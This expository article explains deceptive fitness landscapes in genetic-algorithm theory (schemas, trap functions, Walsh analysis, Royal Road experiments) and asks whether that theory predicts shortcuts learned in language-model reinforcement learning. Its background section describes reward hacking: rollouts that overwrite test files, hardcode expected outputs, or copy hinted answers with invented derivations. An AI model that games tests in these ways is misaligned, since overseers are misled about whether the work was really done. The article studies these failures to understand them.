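# Deceptive fitness landscapes and shortcut strategies in language model reinforcement learning

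## Background: search by selection, and how language models are trained on rewards

A deceptive fitness landscape is a search problem in which following the score leads away from the best solution. The idea comes from research on genetic algorithms, programs that search for good solutions by copying, mixing and slightly altering the best ones found so far. To understand when these programs fail, researchers developed a theory of misleading problems and a set of measurements meant to identify them in advance. Language models now go through a training stage much like this search. The model produces many attempts at a task, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. Quite often, the model learns to earn its reward in a way nobody wanted, for instance by editing the tests that its code had to pass.

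"Deceptive" describes the fitness landscape, not whether a model lies. A landscape can be deceptive when the candidates are bridge designs or train timetables, and a model trained on a landscape that isn't deceptive could still mislead its users.

### Fitness landscapes

The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the idea of a fitness landscape in 1932. He pictured every possible genotype as a place on a map, with its reproductive success as the height of the ground there. Stadler's *Fitness Landscapes* sets out the modern definition, which has three parts: a set of candidates, a score for each candidate, and a rule about which candidates are neighbours. The first two come from the problem, while the third, which is the easiest to forget, comes from the search method.

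*Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?* (Aleti, Wallace and Wagner, 2019) treats anything a search can reach in one step as a neighbour, so a different way of moving gives a different landscape. For example, if a search over the 256 strings of eight bits changes one bit at a time, every string has eight neighbours. If the search can also swap the values at two positions, 01000000 and 00000001 become neighbours instead of being two steps apart, which changes the landscape without changing any string's score.

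A local optimum, or peak, is a candidate that beats all its neighbours, even if a better one exists further away, so changing which candidates count as neighbours can remove it. In *Combinatorial Landscape Analysis for Dominating Set and Vertex Coloring*, Gasse, Heinen and colleagues (2026) proved that this happens in graph colouring, where the task is to colour a set of dots with as few colours as possible so that any two dots joined by a line have different colours.

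One of their families, the crown graphs, has a member small enough to check by hand. It has three dots a1, a2, a3 above three dots b1, b2, b3, and each dot is joined to the two in the other row that are not directly opposite it. Two colours are enough, one for each row. But a search may reach a legal colouring that uses three, with red for a1 and b1, green for a2 and b2, and blue for a3 and b3. A search that recolours one dot at a time is then stuck, because any single change either creates a clash or brings in a fourth colour. A search that can also exchange the colours of two dots can escape. Exchanging a1 with b2 leaves the top row green, green, blue and the bottom row red, red, blue, which is still legal. Then a3 can turn green and b3 can turn red, leaving only two colours.

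Gasse and colleagues proved that, for crown graphs in general, a search that only recolours single vertices has inferior local optima, and that allowing exchanges as well removes them. They also constructed another family of graphs where inferior optima remain even with exchanges. A search can reach a minor peak without the landscape being deceptive, because deception requires the broad trends in the scores to point the wrong way.

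### One generation of a genetic algorithm

John Holland first described genetic algorithms in the 1960s. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) lays out a simple version. The program starts with a random population of bit strings, then repeats a loop of scoring, selection, crossover and mutation. Each pass is called a generation.

Suppose the score is the number of 1s, and the population has four members: 11010100 and 00100111, which score 4 each, and 10000100 and 01100000, which score 2 each. The average is 3. *A genetic algorithm tutorial* (Whitley, 1994) explains that in the standard algorithm, a string's fitness is its score divided by the population's average, so the first two strings have a fitness of 1.33 and the other two 0.67. Selection fills a pool of parents by drawing strings with probability proportional to fitness. On average, each of the better strings gets 1.33 places in the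 pool, and each of the worse ones gets 0.67.

Whitley distinguishes a string's score, which depends only on the string, from its fitness, which also depends on the other strings in the population. Many writers use the two words interchangeably. A string that scores 4 has a fitness of 1.33 here, but would have a fitness of only 0.67 in a population with an average score of 6.

Next, the program pairs up parents and crosses some of the pairs over by cutting both strings at the same random point and swapping the tails. If the two better strings pair up and the cut falls after the fourth position, the children are 11010111 and 00100100, with scores of 6 and 2. The first child has the useful half of each parent. Mutation then flips each bit with some small probability (Mitchell gives 0.001 as an example). A flip at the third position of the better child would give 11110111, which scores 7, but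 a flip elsewhere could lower the score. The children replace their parents and the loop repeats, typically for 50 to 500 generations.

Which candidates are neighbours depends on how the search produces new ones. Jones argued in *One Operator, One Landscape* that each way of producing new candidates has its own landscape, so a genetic algorithm moves over several at once. In the example, crossover took 11010100 to 11010111 in one step, where single flips would have needed two. This was possible only because 00100111 was available to pair with. A string crossed with a copy of itself produces nothing new. Anyone asking whether a problem is deceptive therefore has to specify the search method.

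### Training on rewards from a checker

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and randomly samples one according to those probabilities. These probabilities define the model's policy, which is its probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A rollout is one complete output sampled during training and then scored. The reward usually comes only at the end of the rollout, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026).

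The score used to come mostly from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for a simpler scheme in which a verification function replaces the reward model. The function gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. This works wherever a program can check the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games.

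In the best-known demonstration, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a model called R1-Zero for correct final answers, for programs that passed a set of test cases, and for keeping to a prescribed format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because, in its experience, language models tended to learn to exploit their flaws during large-scale training.

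### One step of GRPO

The algorithm behind R1-Zero was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A single step takes a prompt, say a mathematics problem, and samples a group of rollouts from the current policy. The checker gives each rollout a reward. The algorithm then works out an advantage for each rollout, which is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

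advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.433 when calculated by dividing by the full group size, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The values for other groups of eight are as follows.

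| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

If only one rollout in a group succeeds, training strongly reinforces it. The model learns nothing about the task from a group in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, because no rollout's reward differs from the group mean.

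The last part of the step changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. The update makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by moving a probability far from its old value. In the original version and in recent ones such as *ReMaRL* (2026), all the tokens of a rollout share one advantage, so the update also reinforces any pointless detour in a correct solution.

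Many versions also subtract a penalty for drift, which is the policy's distance from a reference model multiplied by a coefficient. The reference is usually the model from the start of training. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, with 64 rollouts per question. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.001, with 16 rollouts, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the weak penalty kept the policy close to a recent version of the model rather than to the original. *SmartSnap* (2025) trains with no such penalty. Where the penalty is small or absent, little in the objective stops the model from abandoning its original behavior for one that earns more reward.

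GRPO resembles a genetic algorithm. Both generate varied candidates, score them, and favour those that beat the current average. GRPO's advantage depends on the other samples in the group, just as Whitley's fitness depends on the rest of the population. But GRPO keeps no stored population and has no crossover. It samples each new group from the policy, so what the search can reach next depends on what the model is already reasonably likely to write. Stadler would reserve the term "fitness landscape" for cases where the score depends only on the candidate itself and stays roughly constant over time. Rewards from a fixed checker meet this condition but advantages do not, which is a reason to define the landscape using rewards.

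### Shortcuts and reward hacking

A strategy is a group of rollouts that solve a task in the same way and that training tends to reinforce together. A shortcut is a strategy that earns reward in a way the designers did not want, and reward hacking is a shortcut that exploits a fault in the reward.

Suppose the prompt contains a program with a bug, and the reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Of eight rollouts, one repairs the bug, two overwrite the test file with tests that cannot fail, and five fail. The mean reward is 0.375, and the three rollouts that passed each get an advantage of +1.29. The reward doesn't distinguish the repair from the tampering, and because two rollouts tampered, tampering gets about twice as much total reinforcement. This is reward hacking. Making the test file read-only would prevent this tampering, but a rollout could still pass by writing a program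 that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without computing them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes solutions that pass verification without being correct as the only failure mode of RLVR, which may be true, but the category is broad.

Reasoning tasks also have shortcuts. If a question has four options and the checker compares only the final letter, a blind guess gets the reward a quarter of the time. On a problem where reasoning succeeds one time in ten, guessing gets more reward on average. The prompt may also contain a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C, and the model may copy C and attach a plausible-looking derivation. If C is correct, the checker is right to accept it. The designers wanted reasoning but rewarded only the final letter, so this is a shortcut, but not reward hacking in the narrow sense. Yang and colleagues use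 "reward hacking" more broadly, for any exploitation of a reward that is an imperfect proxy for the real goal, which would include copying the hint. They separately warn that rewarding only outcomes can produce models that are right for the wrong reasons.

A small experiment shows why someone might apply the older theory here. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) used GRPO to train language models of between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on Boat Race, a game on a small text grid in which a boat earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The game's designers want the boat to complete laps, but the models learnt to step on and off a single arrow tile. The reward levelled off at about 22 for the two largest models, although budget limits ended the largest model's runs before full convergence. Completing laps would have earned roughly 50 on the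 same reward, by the paper's estimate, but GRPO could not reinforce this behaviour because training never sampled a policy that completed laps.

The boat therefore failed even by the measure it was trained on, because the search found an easy gain nearby and did not reach a larger one elsewhere. Researchers on genetic algorithms worried about this kind of failure. Overwriting a test file is a less obvious fit, because it earns the same reward as an honest repair, so the search has no higher score to miss. Can tools built to predict when a search will be misled also predict which shortcuts a language model will learn, ideally before the training run?

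## Theory: what makes a landscape deceptive

The theory of deception concerns the average scores of groups of similar candidates. If the groups that look best early in a search do not contain the best solution, selection will tend to concentrate on the wrong groups. Most of the theory deals with strings of 0s and 1s, because their groups are easy to list and average.

### Schemas and building blocks

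A schema is a template that fixes some positions of a string and leaves the others free, with an asterisk marking each free position. The schema `1*0` has two instances, 100 and 110. A schema's order is the number of fixed positions, and its defining length is the distance from the first fixed position to the last, so for `1*0` both are two. An eight-bit string is an instance of 256 schemas, since each of its positions can be fixed or free. Scoring the string gives a little evidence about the average fitness of each schema's instances.

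Holland's schema theorem of 1975 puts a lower limit on how many instances of a schema to expect in the next generation. Stillwell (2001), in *Studies in Evolutionary Algorithms*, derives it by starting with selection, which multiplies the schema's count by the average score of its instances divided by the average score of the population. Crossover can then cut the schema apart, which is more likely if its fixed positions are far from each other. Mutation can flip one of the fixed positions, which is more likely if there are many. Together these give:

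expected count ≥ current count × (schema average / population average) × (1 − c × d / (L − 1)) × (1 − m)^k

Here c is the probability that a pair of parents crosses over, d is the defining length, L is the length of the string, m is the probability of mutation per bit, and k is the order.

The four-string population in the background example had an average score of 3, and one member, 11010100, scored 4. That string is the only instance of each of the schemas `11******` and `11*****0`. If c is 0.7 and m is 0.001, the theorem gives a minimum of 1.20 expected instances for the first schema and 0.40 for the second. Selection favours them equally, but every possible crossover point falls between the first and last fixed positions of the second. These are lower limits because crossover can also create new instances of a schema. Stephens and Waelbroeck (1996), in *Analysis of the Effective Degrees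 of Freedom in Genetic Algorithms*, derived exact equations that include the new instances.

Short schemas with few fixed positions therefore multiply for as long as their instances score above average. The building block hypothesis goes further, holding that a genetic algorithm first finds good low-order schemas and then uses crossover to combine them into good higher-order ones, until it has assembled a whole solution (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993, *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*). The schema theorem does not establish this, since it only covers schemas already in the population, and *Potholes on the Royal Road* (Belding, 2001) still described the hypothesis as controversial. But if genetic algorithms do work roughly like this, problems where high-scoring low-order schemas lead away from the best solution should be hard for them.

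### A three-bit trap

Schemas compete if they fix the same positions but give them different values. For example, `0**` competes with `1**`, and `00*`, `01*`, `10*` and `11*` all compete with each other. The deceptive attractor is the inferior solution towards which the landscape draws the search. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) says that a set of competing schemas is usually defined as deceptive if the schema containing the attractor has an average fitness at least as high as any other in the set. A problem is fully deceptive if every set of competing schemas is deceptive, except the set that fixes every position, where each schema is a single string.

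The standard example is a trap function, which scores a string of bits only by how many 1s it contains. The score is high when there are no 1s, falls steadily to zero as 1s are added, and then climbs to its maximum when every bit is 1. A three-bit trap is small enough to check completely.

| Number of 1s | Strings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | 0 |
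| 3 | 111 | 1.0 |

The best string is 111. The four instances of `0**` are 000, 001, 010 and 011, which score 0.9, 0.45, 0.45 and 0, so the schema averages 0.45. The instances of `1**` are 100, 101, 110 and 111, which score 0.45, 0, 0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.3625. The other two positions give the same averages because the score depends only on the number of 1s, so 0 has a higher average score than 1 at every position.

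Schemas that fix two positions also favour 000 over 111. `00*` averages 0.675, the mean of 0.9 and 0.45, while `11*` averages 0.5, the mean of 0 and 1.0. The mixed schemas `01*` and `10*` average 0.225. Although 111 is the best string, all of its neighbours score zero, which lowers the average of every schema that contains it. The trap is therefore fully deceptive, with 000 as the attractor.

For longer strings, checking every schema quickly becomes tedious. Deb and Goldberg found conditions that are sufficient for full deception when the score depends only on the number of 1s. Let f(u) be the score of a string with u 1s, and let L be the length of the string. If the optimum is all 1s and the attractor is all 0s, the conditions are as follows.

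| Condition | In the three-bit trap |
|---|---|
| f(L) > f(0) | 1.0 > 0.9 |
| f(0) > f(L) + f(L − 1) − f(1) | 0.9 > 1.0 + 0 − 0.45 = 0.55 |
| f(i) ≥ f(j) for i from 1 to L/2 (rounded down), and j from i + 1 to L − i | f(1) ≥ f(2), or 0.45 ≥ 0 |

The first condition makes 111 the optimum. The second, with f(1) moved to the other side, requires 000 and 001 together to score more than 111 and 110 together, which is the comparison between `00*` and `11*`. The third requires scores near the attractor to be at least as high as those further away.

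Deb and colleagues also give a threshold for trap functions. If the attractor scores a, the optimum scores b, and strings with z 1s score zero, the trap is fully deceptive when a/b is greater than (2 − 1/(L − z)) / (2 − 1/z). For a three-bit trap where strings with two 1s score zero, the threshold is two thirds. If 000 scored only 0.6 and strings with a single 1 scored 0.3, `1**` would average 0.325 and `0**` would average 0.3. The averages would then favour the optimum, so the landscape would no longer be deceptive, although 000 would still be a local optimum.

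Whitley (1990), in *Fundamental Principles of Deception in Genetic Search*, proved that the attractor of a fully deceptive problem must be the complement of the optimum, differing from it at every position. Suppose they both began with 1. The schema `1**` would contain both, so if it won its competition, it would point towards the optimum as well as the attractor. An inferior solution that shares even one bit with the optimum therefore cannot be the attractor of a fully deceptive problem, though it may still attract the search. As Deb and colleagues note, the attractor doesn't have to be a local optimum.

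The three-bit trap has only eight possible strings, so solving it doesn't require a genetic algorithm. Researchers make larger problems by putting several deceptive functions side by side and adding their scores. Each block in such a problem can settle at either 000 or 111, so ten three-bit traps make a 30-bit problem with 1,024 local optima, only one of which has 111 in every block.

### Walsh analysis

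Bethke's 1980 dissertation introduced a way to find where a function's misleading information comes from. Forrest and Mitchell describe the method, called Walsh analysis, as a series of corrections. The first estimate of a string's score is the average over all strings. The next adds a correction for each position, based on how much better or worse strings with the same value at that position do on average. Further corrections cover pairs of positions, then groups of three, and so on until the estimate is exact. Each correction adds or subtracts a Walsh coefficient, depending on whether the string has an even or odd number of 1s in the positions covered.

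In the three-bit trap, the overall average is 0.40625. The coefficient is 0.04375 for each single position, 0.18125 for each pair, and −0.18125 for all three positions together. These values give the following estimates for the attractor and the optimum.

| Corrections included | Estimate for 000 | Estimate for 111 |
|---|---|---|
| None (overall average) | 0.406 | 0.406 |
| Single positions | 0.538 | 0.275 |
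| Single positions and pairs | 1.081 | 0.819 |
| All | 0.900 | 1.000 |

The attractor has a higher estimated fitness than the optimum until the last correction is added. A genetic algorithm gets good estimates of low-order schemas much sooner than of high-order ones, because about half of a random population matches any one-position schema but only an eighth matches any three-position schema. Bethke suggested that a problem would be easy if its large coefficients belonged to small groups of positions close together. He could also construct misleading problems by choosing the coefficients directly. *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms* (Liepins and Vose, 1991) describes his method, which assigns a positive coefficient to every single position, a negative one to every group of a chosen larger, odd size, and zero to the rest. The trap's coefficients are likewise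 positive for single positions and negative for its group of three, but its coefficients for pairs aren't zero.

Goldberg later called such functions deceptive. Walsh analysis is useful for constructing them, but it is a poor way to predict whether a new problem will be difficult, because calculating the coefficients requires the score of every string. Forrest and Mitchell point out that running the genetic algorithm to see how it does takes much less computation.

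### Changing the code

The attractor and the optimum in the trap differ in all three bits. This distance depends on the code, which is the choice of which string stands for which candidate. Liepins and Vose describe a fully deceptive function for every string length above two, and a change of code that makes each one fully easy, so that every schema competition favours the optimum. Their change of code also makes the trap here fully easy.

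| Old string | New string | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 0.9 |
| 111 | 001 | 1.0 |
| 101 | 010 | 0 |
| 010 | 011 | 0.45 |
| 011 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.45 |
| 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 001 | 111 | 0.45 |

The optimum is now 001. The schemas `0**`, `*0*` and `**1` each average 0.5875, while their competitors each average 0.225. The optimum's schemas also have the highest average for every pair of positions. The candidates and their scores are the same as before, but the old attractor is now one bit away from the optimum, so a single mutation can turn one into the other.

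A better code can in principle remove any deception, but Forrest and Mitchell say that finding one is usually intractable. The new code above works because it puts the optimum next to the attractor, which is hard to do without knowing where the optimum is.

### The minimal deceptive problem

Goldberg's minimal deceptive problem (1987) has two bits, and its optimum is 11. Average scores can favor 0 over 1 at only one of the two positions. If `0*` had a higher average than `1*`, and `*0` a higher average than `*1`, adding the two inequalities would show that 00 scores higher than 11, so 11 could not be the optimum.

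Suppose 00 scores 0.9, 01 scores 0.5, 10 scores 0 and 11 scores 1.0. The best string is 11, but strings that begin with 0 average 0.7 and those that begin with 1 average only 0.5, so the averages favor the wrong first bit. They favor the correct second bit, since strings that end in 1 average 0.75 and those that end in 0 average 0.45. Goldberg found that a genetic algorithm usually reaches 11 despite the misleading averages for the first bit.

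A hand calculation shows how. Take a very large population with equal numbers of the four strings and no mutation, in which every pair of parents crosses over between the two positions. At first the misleading average reduces the share of strings beginning with 1, from 50% to 41% in two generations. But selection keeps removing 10, which scores nothing, so 11 makes up a growing share of the strings that begin with 1. By then, strings beginning with 1 average 0.69 and those beginning with 0 average 0.62, so the averages now favor 1 in the first position. By the fifth generation, 11 makes up half the population.

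The starting population matters. If 90% of it is 00 and the other three strings make up the rest equally, nearly every 11 crosses with a 00 and breaks up. The share of 11 falls from 3.3% to 0.2% in one generation. In *Genetic Algorithms and Walsh Functions*, Goldberg later extended the analysis of deception to include disruption by operators such as crossover.

Stillwell describes a problem in which one misleading position is far more harmful. The string consists of a switch bit followed by two sections of equal length. If the switch is 0, the score is 0.9 times the proportion of 1s in the first section. If the switch is 1, the score is the square of the proportion of 1s in the second section. The highest score is therefore 0.9 with the switch at 0 and 1.0 with the switch at 1.

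With sections of 20 bits each, random strings score 0.45 on average if their switch is 0 and about 0.26 if it is 1. Selection soon eliminates the strings with the switch at 1, and Stillwell reports that standard genetic algorithms cannot solve the problem unless the sections are short. In Goldberg's problem, a quarter of a random population is the optimum, so the optimum's high score affects selection immediately. In this problem, only about one random string in two million has the right switch and a perfect second section. The better option scores higher only after the search has developed it, but selection acts on both options before either has been developed.

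### Are only deceptive problems hard?

Das and Whitley (1991) state the strongest version of the theory in their title, *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*. The argument for it is simple. Suppose a problem is not deceptive, so that at every position the value with the higher average fitness is also the value in the optimum. A search could then estimate the two averages at each position, choose the better value, and combine the choices to get the optimum. On the three-bit trap, this method would wrongly produce 000.

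*Gray Box Optimization for Mk Landscapes (NK Landscapes and MAX-kSAT)* later proved that, when the score is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few positions, an optimiser with access to the separate parts can calculate schema averages and solve non-deceptive problems efficiently. An ordinary genetic algorithm has access only to the total scores of the strings it has tried.

Grefenstette (1992), in *Deception Considered Harmful*, objected to this gap between the theory's averages and those in a population. The definition of deception uses a schema's static average, taken over every string that matches it. Selection responds to the observed average, taken over only the matching strings in the current population. The two should be close in a large random population, but selection immediately starts to change which strings are there. Belding says more bluntly that a schema has no single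 true fitness for the population to estimate. The reversal in the two-bit problem above is an example, as the static average of `1*` stayed at 0.5 while its observed average rose to 0.69.

Grefenstette gave two counterexamples, which Stillwell sets out in detail. One is deceptive but easy. Each string encodes two numbers between 0 and 1, x and y, in ten bits each. The score is x² + 10y² when y is below 0.995, and 2(1 − x)² + 10y² otherwise. The optimum is x = 0 and y = 1, which scores 12. But the first formula applies to over 99% of strings, so the static averages favour a 1 at every bit of x.

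A standard genetic algorithm solves this easily. Because y affects the score much more than x does, the population first moves towards high values of y. Once y passes 0.995, the second formula applies, and strings with a low x begin to score better. The algorithm succeeds as long as some of those strings have survived until then. By that point the population occupies a part of the landscape that is not deceptive, even though the landscape as a whole is.

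The other counterexample is hard but not deceptive. A number x, again between 0 and 1 and encoded in ten bits, scores x² unless it is exactly 0, in which case it scores 2,048. This score is large enough to raise the average of every schema containing 0000000000 above that of all its competitors. For example, `0*********` has a static average of about 4.1, and `1*********` has one of about 0.6. By the definition, then, no schema is misleading. But in a population without 0000000000, the observed averages of these two schemas are about 0.1 and 0.6, so the population moves toward large values of x.

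Stillwell says this problem is impossible for genetic algorithms, which is a slight exaggeration for ten bits. An initial population of 100 random strings has about a 9% chance of including the optimum, and selection would then copy it quickly. With 30 bits, the chance would be about one in ten million.

This example also shows the limits of Das and Whitley's claim. Knowing the static averages would make the problem trivial, but a search could learn them only by first finding the optimum. The claim is reasonable when the averages are available or easy to estimate, but for a genetic algorithm with a few hundred strings they are often neither.

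A partially deceptive problem is not necessarily hard. Louis and Rawlins, in *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception*, describe partially deceptive problems that are easy for genetic algorithms with crossover but difficult for hill-climbers, which make small changes to a single string and keep the improvements. Forrest and Mitchell add that genetic algorithms can easily handle slight deception.

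### The Tanese functions

Forrest and Mitchell's main evidence came from a puzzle in Reiko Tanese's 1989 dissertation. Tanese built test functions on 32-bit strings. Each function is a sum of 32 terms, and each term depends on a fixed group of positions, with the same group size throughout the function. A term adds its weight to the score if the number of 1s in its group has the required parity (even or odd), and subtracts it otherwise. Tanese chose the required parities so that one random string would satisfy every term.

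According to Bethke's analysis, functions with small groups should have been fairly easy. But with groups of four, the genetic algorithm found the optimum on only 3 of 64 functions, even with five attempts at each. A hill-climber with random restarts found it on 23, using the same number of evaluations. With groups of eight, neither method found the optimum, but the hill-climber got closer to it.

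Forrest and Mitchell repeated the experiment with groups of eight and changed one thing at a time, using 20 new functions for each version.

| Search method and problem | Runs that found the optimum | Average best score, as % of optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, 32 bits | 0 of 20 | 88.1 |
| The same without crossover | 0 of 20 | 88.4 |
| Genetic algorithm, 32 bits, each group within 10 adjacent positions | 0 of 20 | 92.3 |
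| Hill-climber, 32 bits | 0 of 20 | 95.4 |
| Genetic algorithm, 128 bits | 19 of 20 | 99.97 |
| The same without crossover | 17 of 20 | 99.85 |
| Hill-climber, 128 bits | 20 of 20 | 100 |

Lengthening the strings from 32 to 128 bits made the problem much easier, even though it vastly increased the number of possible strings, because the terms overlapped less. Each position belongs to eight terms on average in the 32-bit strings, but only two in the 128-bit strings. With more overlap, a change that satisfies one term tends to upset several others, whereas with less, the search can satisfy the terms almost independently. Keeping each term's positions close together, so that crossover would be less likely to separate them, helped only a little.

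A second, smaller problem was that low-order schemas didn't help the search, though they didn't mislead it either. If a schema leaves any of a term's positions free, the strings that match it are equally likely to have the right or wrong parity for that term. With groups of eight, every schema with fewer than eight fixed positions therefore has the same average fitness. This explains why removing crossover made no significant difference.

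Goldberg had suggested that these functions might contain some deception. Forrest and Mitchell proved that they cannot be fully deceptive, because the schema containing the optimum wins or ties in every competition. Whether they contain any deception depends on how the definition treats ties, which are very common in these functions. For example, when the groups have even size, flipping every bit in a string leaves its score unchanged. One definition in use at the time would class the functions as "GA-easy", which Forrest and Mitchell called "clearly a bad use of terminology", even though the genetic algorithm had failed on them in all of those 32-bit runs.

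The Tanese functions are unusual, so results on them do not show how often overlap is the main difficulty in real problems. But one class of hard but non-deceptive problems is enough to refute the claim that hard problems must be deceptive, and the experiment with longer strings is strong evidence that overlap causes the difficulty in this case. Forrest and Mitchell list several other factors that can make a problem difficult, including the number of local optima, sampling error, and conflicts between partial solutions, but they had no general theory of how these combine. Later researchers tried to summarise difficulty in a single number calculated in advance, with mixed success.

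Forrest and Mitchell also questioned whether missing the global optimum should always count as failure. In the three-bit trap, a search that ends at 000 still gets 90% of the maximum score, which would be good enough for many engineering problems. Deception would be a serious concern only if the attractor were much worse than the optimum, or worse in a way the score didn't measure.

Their other example of a hard problem without deception is the Royal Road functions, which they designed with Holland to suit genetic algorithms. As Belding describes them, these functions reward complete blocks of 1s in a 64-bit string, and some versions add rewards for combining adjacent blocks. Every rewarded schema contains the optimum, a string of 64 1s. The genetic algorithm still did worse than a hill-climber that flipped one random bit at a time. When a string completed a block, selection also copied the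 0s elsewhere on it, so the population could lose the 1s it needed for the remaining blocks.

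## Theory and experiment: why searches converge too early

On the Royal Road functions, genetic algorithms lost 1s that they needed, although no schema led away from the optimum. This is premature convergence, in which a search loses variety before it has found the best solution it could reach. Deception is a property of the landscape, whereas premature convergence comes from repeatedly copying a limited number of candidates, so it can happen on a landscape that isn't deceptive.

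Crossover can only rearrange values that some string already has. In the background example, each string scored one point for every 1, which makes the landscape among the easiest to search. But all four strings had a 0 in the fifth position, so crossover alone could never have produced 11111111. In a larger population, a value usually becomes rare before it disappears. In his 1975 dissertation, Kenneth De Jong counted a gene (here, one position in the string) as converged once 95% of the population had the same value for it.

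### Strong selection

Stronger selection makes a population lose variety faster. One measure of this is the takeover time, which Rudolph defines as the expected number of iterations selection alone needs to fill a population with copies of its best member, starting from one copy. Goldberg and Deb introduced it in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*.

In tournament selection, for example, the program draws a few strings at random, makes the best of them a parent, and repeats this until it has enough parents. Suppose a share q of the population is not the best string. A tournament of s strings misses the best string only if all s come from that share, which has probability q^s. The share is therefore q^s in the next generation, q^(s²) in the one after, and so on. For a population of n strings, this gives:

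takeover time ≈ (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

With 256 strings, takeover needs about 10.5 generations for tournaments of two and 2.6 for tournaments of sixteen. Selection in proportion to fitness, as in the background example, can be far slower, because the best strings lose most of their advantage as the population's average rises. If the scores start evenly spaced between zero and the maximum, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives about 1,400 generations.

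Early in a run, the best string in the population is rarely the best one the search could reach, so takeover by its copies can be harmful. Suppose the best string so far has six 1s out of eight. If its copies fill the population within ten generations, crossover has only that long to bring in the two missing 1s from other strings.

### Drift

A population also loses variety when selection has no preference, because the program draws parents at random. This sampling error is called genetic drift.

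Suppose that in a population of four strings, two have a 1 at some position, two have a 0, and the position doesn't affect the score. The program draws four parents and can draw the same string more than once. The chance that all four parents have the same value is 2 × (1/2)^4, or 12.5%. The chance of a three-to-one split is 50%, and after such a split, the chance of losing the rarer value in the next draw is about 32%. On average, all four strings have the same value after about 4.6 generations, and half the time that value is 0.

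Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measured drift in larger populations. They gave every string the same score and used selection without crossover or mutation. With 100-bit strings, populations of 100, 200 and 400 became uniform after an average of 205, 394 and 818 generations, or about twice the population size. In each generation, about 37% of the strings left no copies.

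Much of this depends on how the program draws parents. Gulayeva and colleagues also tried a method that spaces its draws evenly, so that strings with equal scores get exactly one copy each. With this method, the populations never became uniform in 100,000 generations.

Drift can also fix the wrong value at a position that does affect the score. Goldberg and Deb describe problems in which each bit adds its own amount to the total. If one bit is worth 100 points and another is worth 1, selection mostly acts on the first. The second can settle at 0 by chance, or because the strings with the 100-point bit happened to have a 0 there.

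### Hitchhiking on the Royal Road

A value hitchhikes when it spreads only because it is on the same string as something beneficial. The Royal Road experiments showed how much this can slow a search.

The simplest Royal Road function divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight. Each block of eight 1s adds 8 points, and an incomplete block adds nothing, so the maximum is 64. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest say the building block hypothesis led them to expect a genetic algorithm to do well, whereas a hill-climber would have to get all eight bits of a block right before its score improved. They ran each method 200 times.

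| Method | Mean evaluations to find the optimum |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill-climber | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill-climber | Never found it within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill-climber | Never found it within 256,000 |

The steepest-ascent climber tries every one-bit change and keeps the best improvement, while the next-ascent climber keeps the first improvement it finds. On this function, a single flip raises the score only if it completes a block that is one bit short, so both usually get stuck. The random-mutation climber flips one random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls. It can therefore keep changing incomplete blocks until it completes one by chance, and it never keeps a flip that breaks a completed block.

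Its speed is also easy to predict. Completing one block on its own takes about 301 evaluations. The last of the eight blocks takes about eight times as long, because seven out of eight flips land in finished blocks and make no progress. The eight stages add up to 6,549 evaluations, close to the measured average.

The genetic algorithm took ten times as long, at least partly because of hitchhiking. Suppose a string completes its first block while its second block reads 01100101. Selection copies the whole string, so the four 0s in the second block spread along with the eight useful 1s in the first. Other strings may have had seven 1s in the second block, but incomplete blocks add nothing to fitness, so selection does not favor them. Crossover can separate the 0s from the completed block, but it is least likely to separate those closest to it.

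Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) reported more direct evidence from an earlier experiment in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*. They used a version of the fitness function with extra rewards for completing adjacent pairs of blocks and then each half of the string. The genetic algorithm needed an average of 590 generations with these intermediate rewards and 427 without, over 50 runs each, although they had expected the rewards to help.

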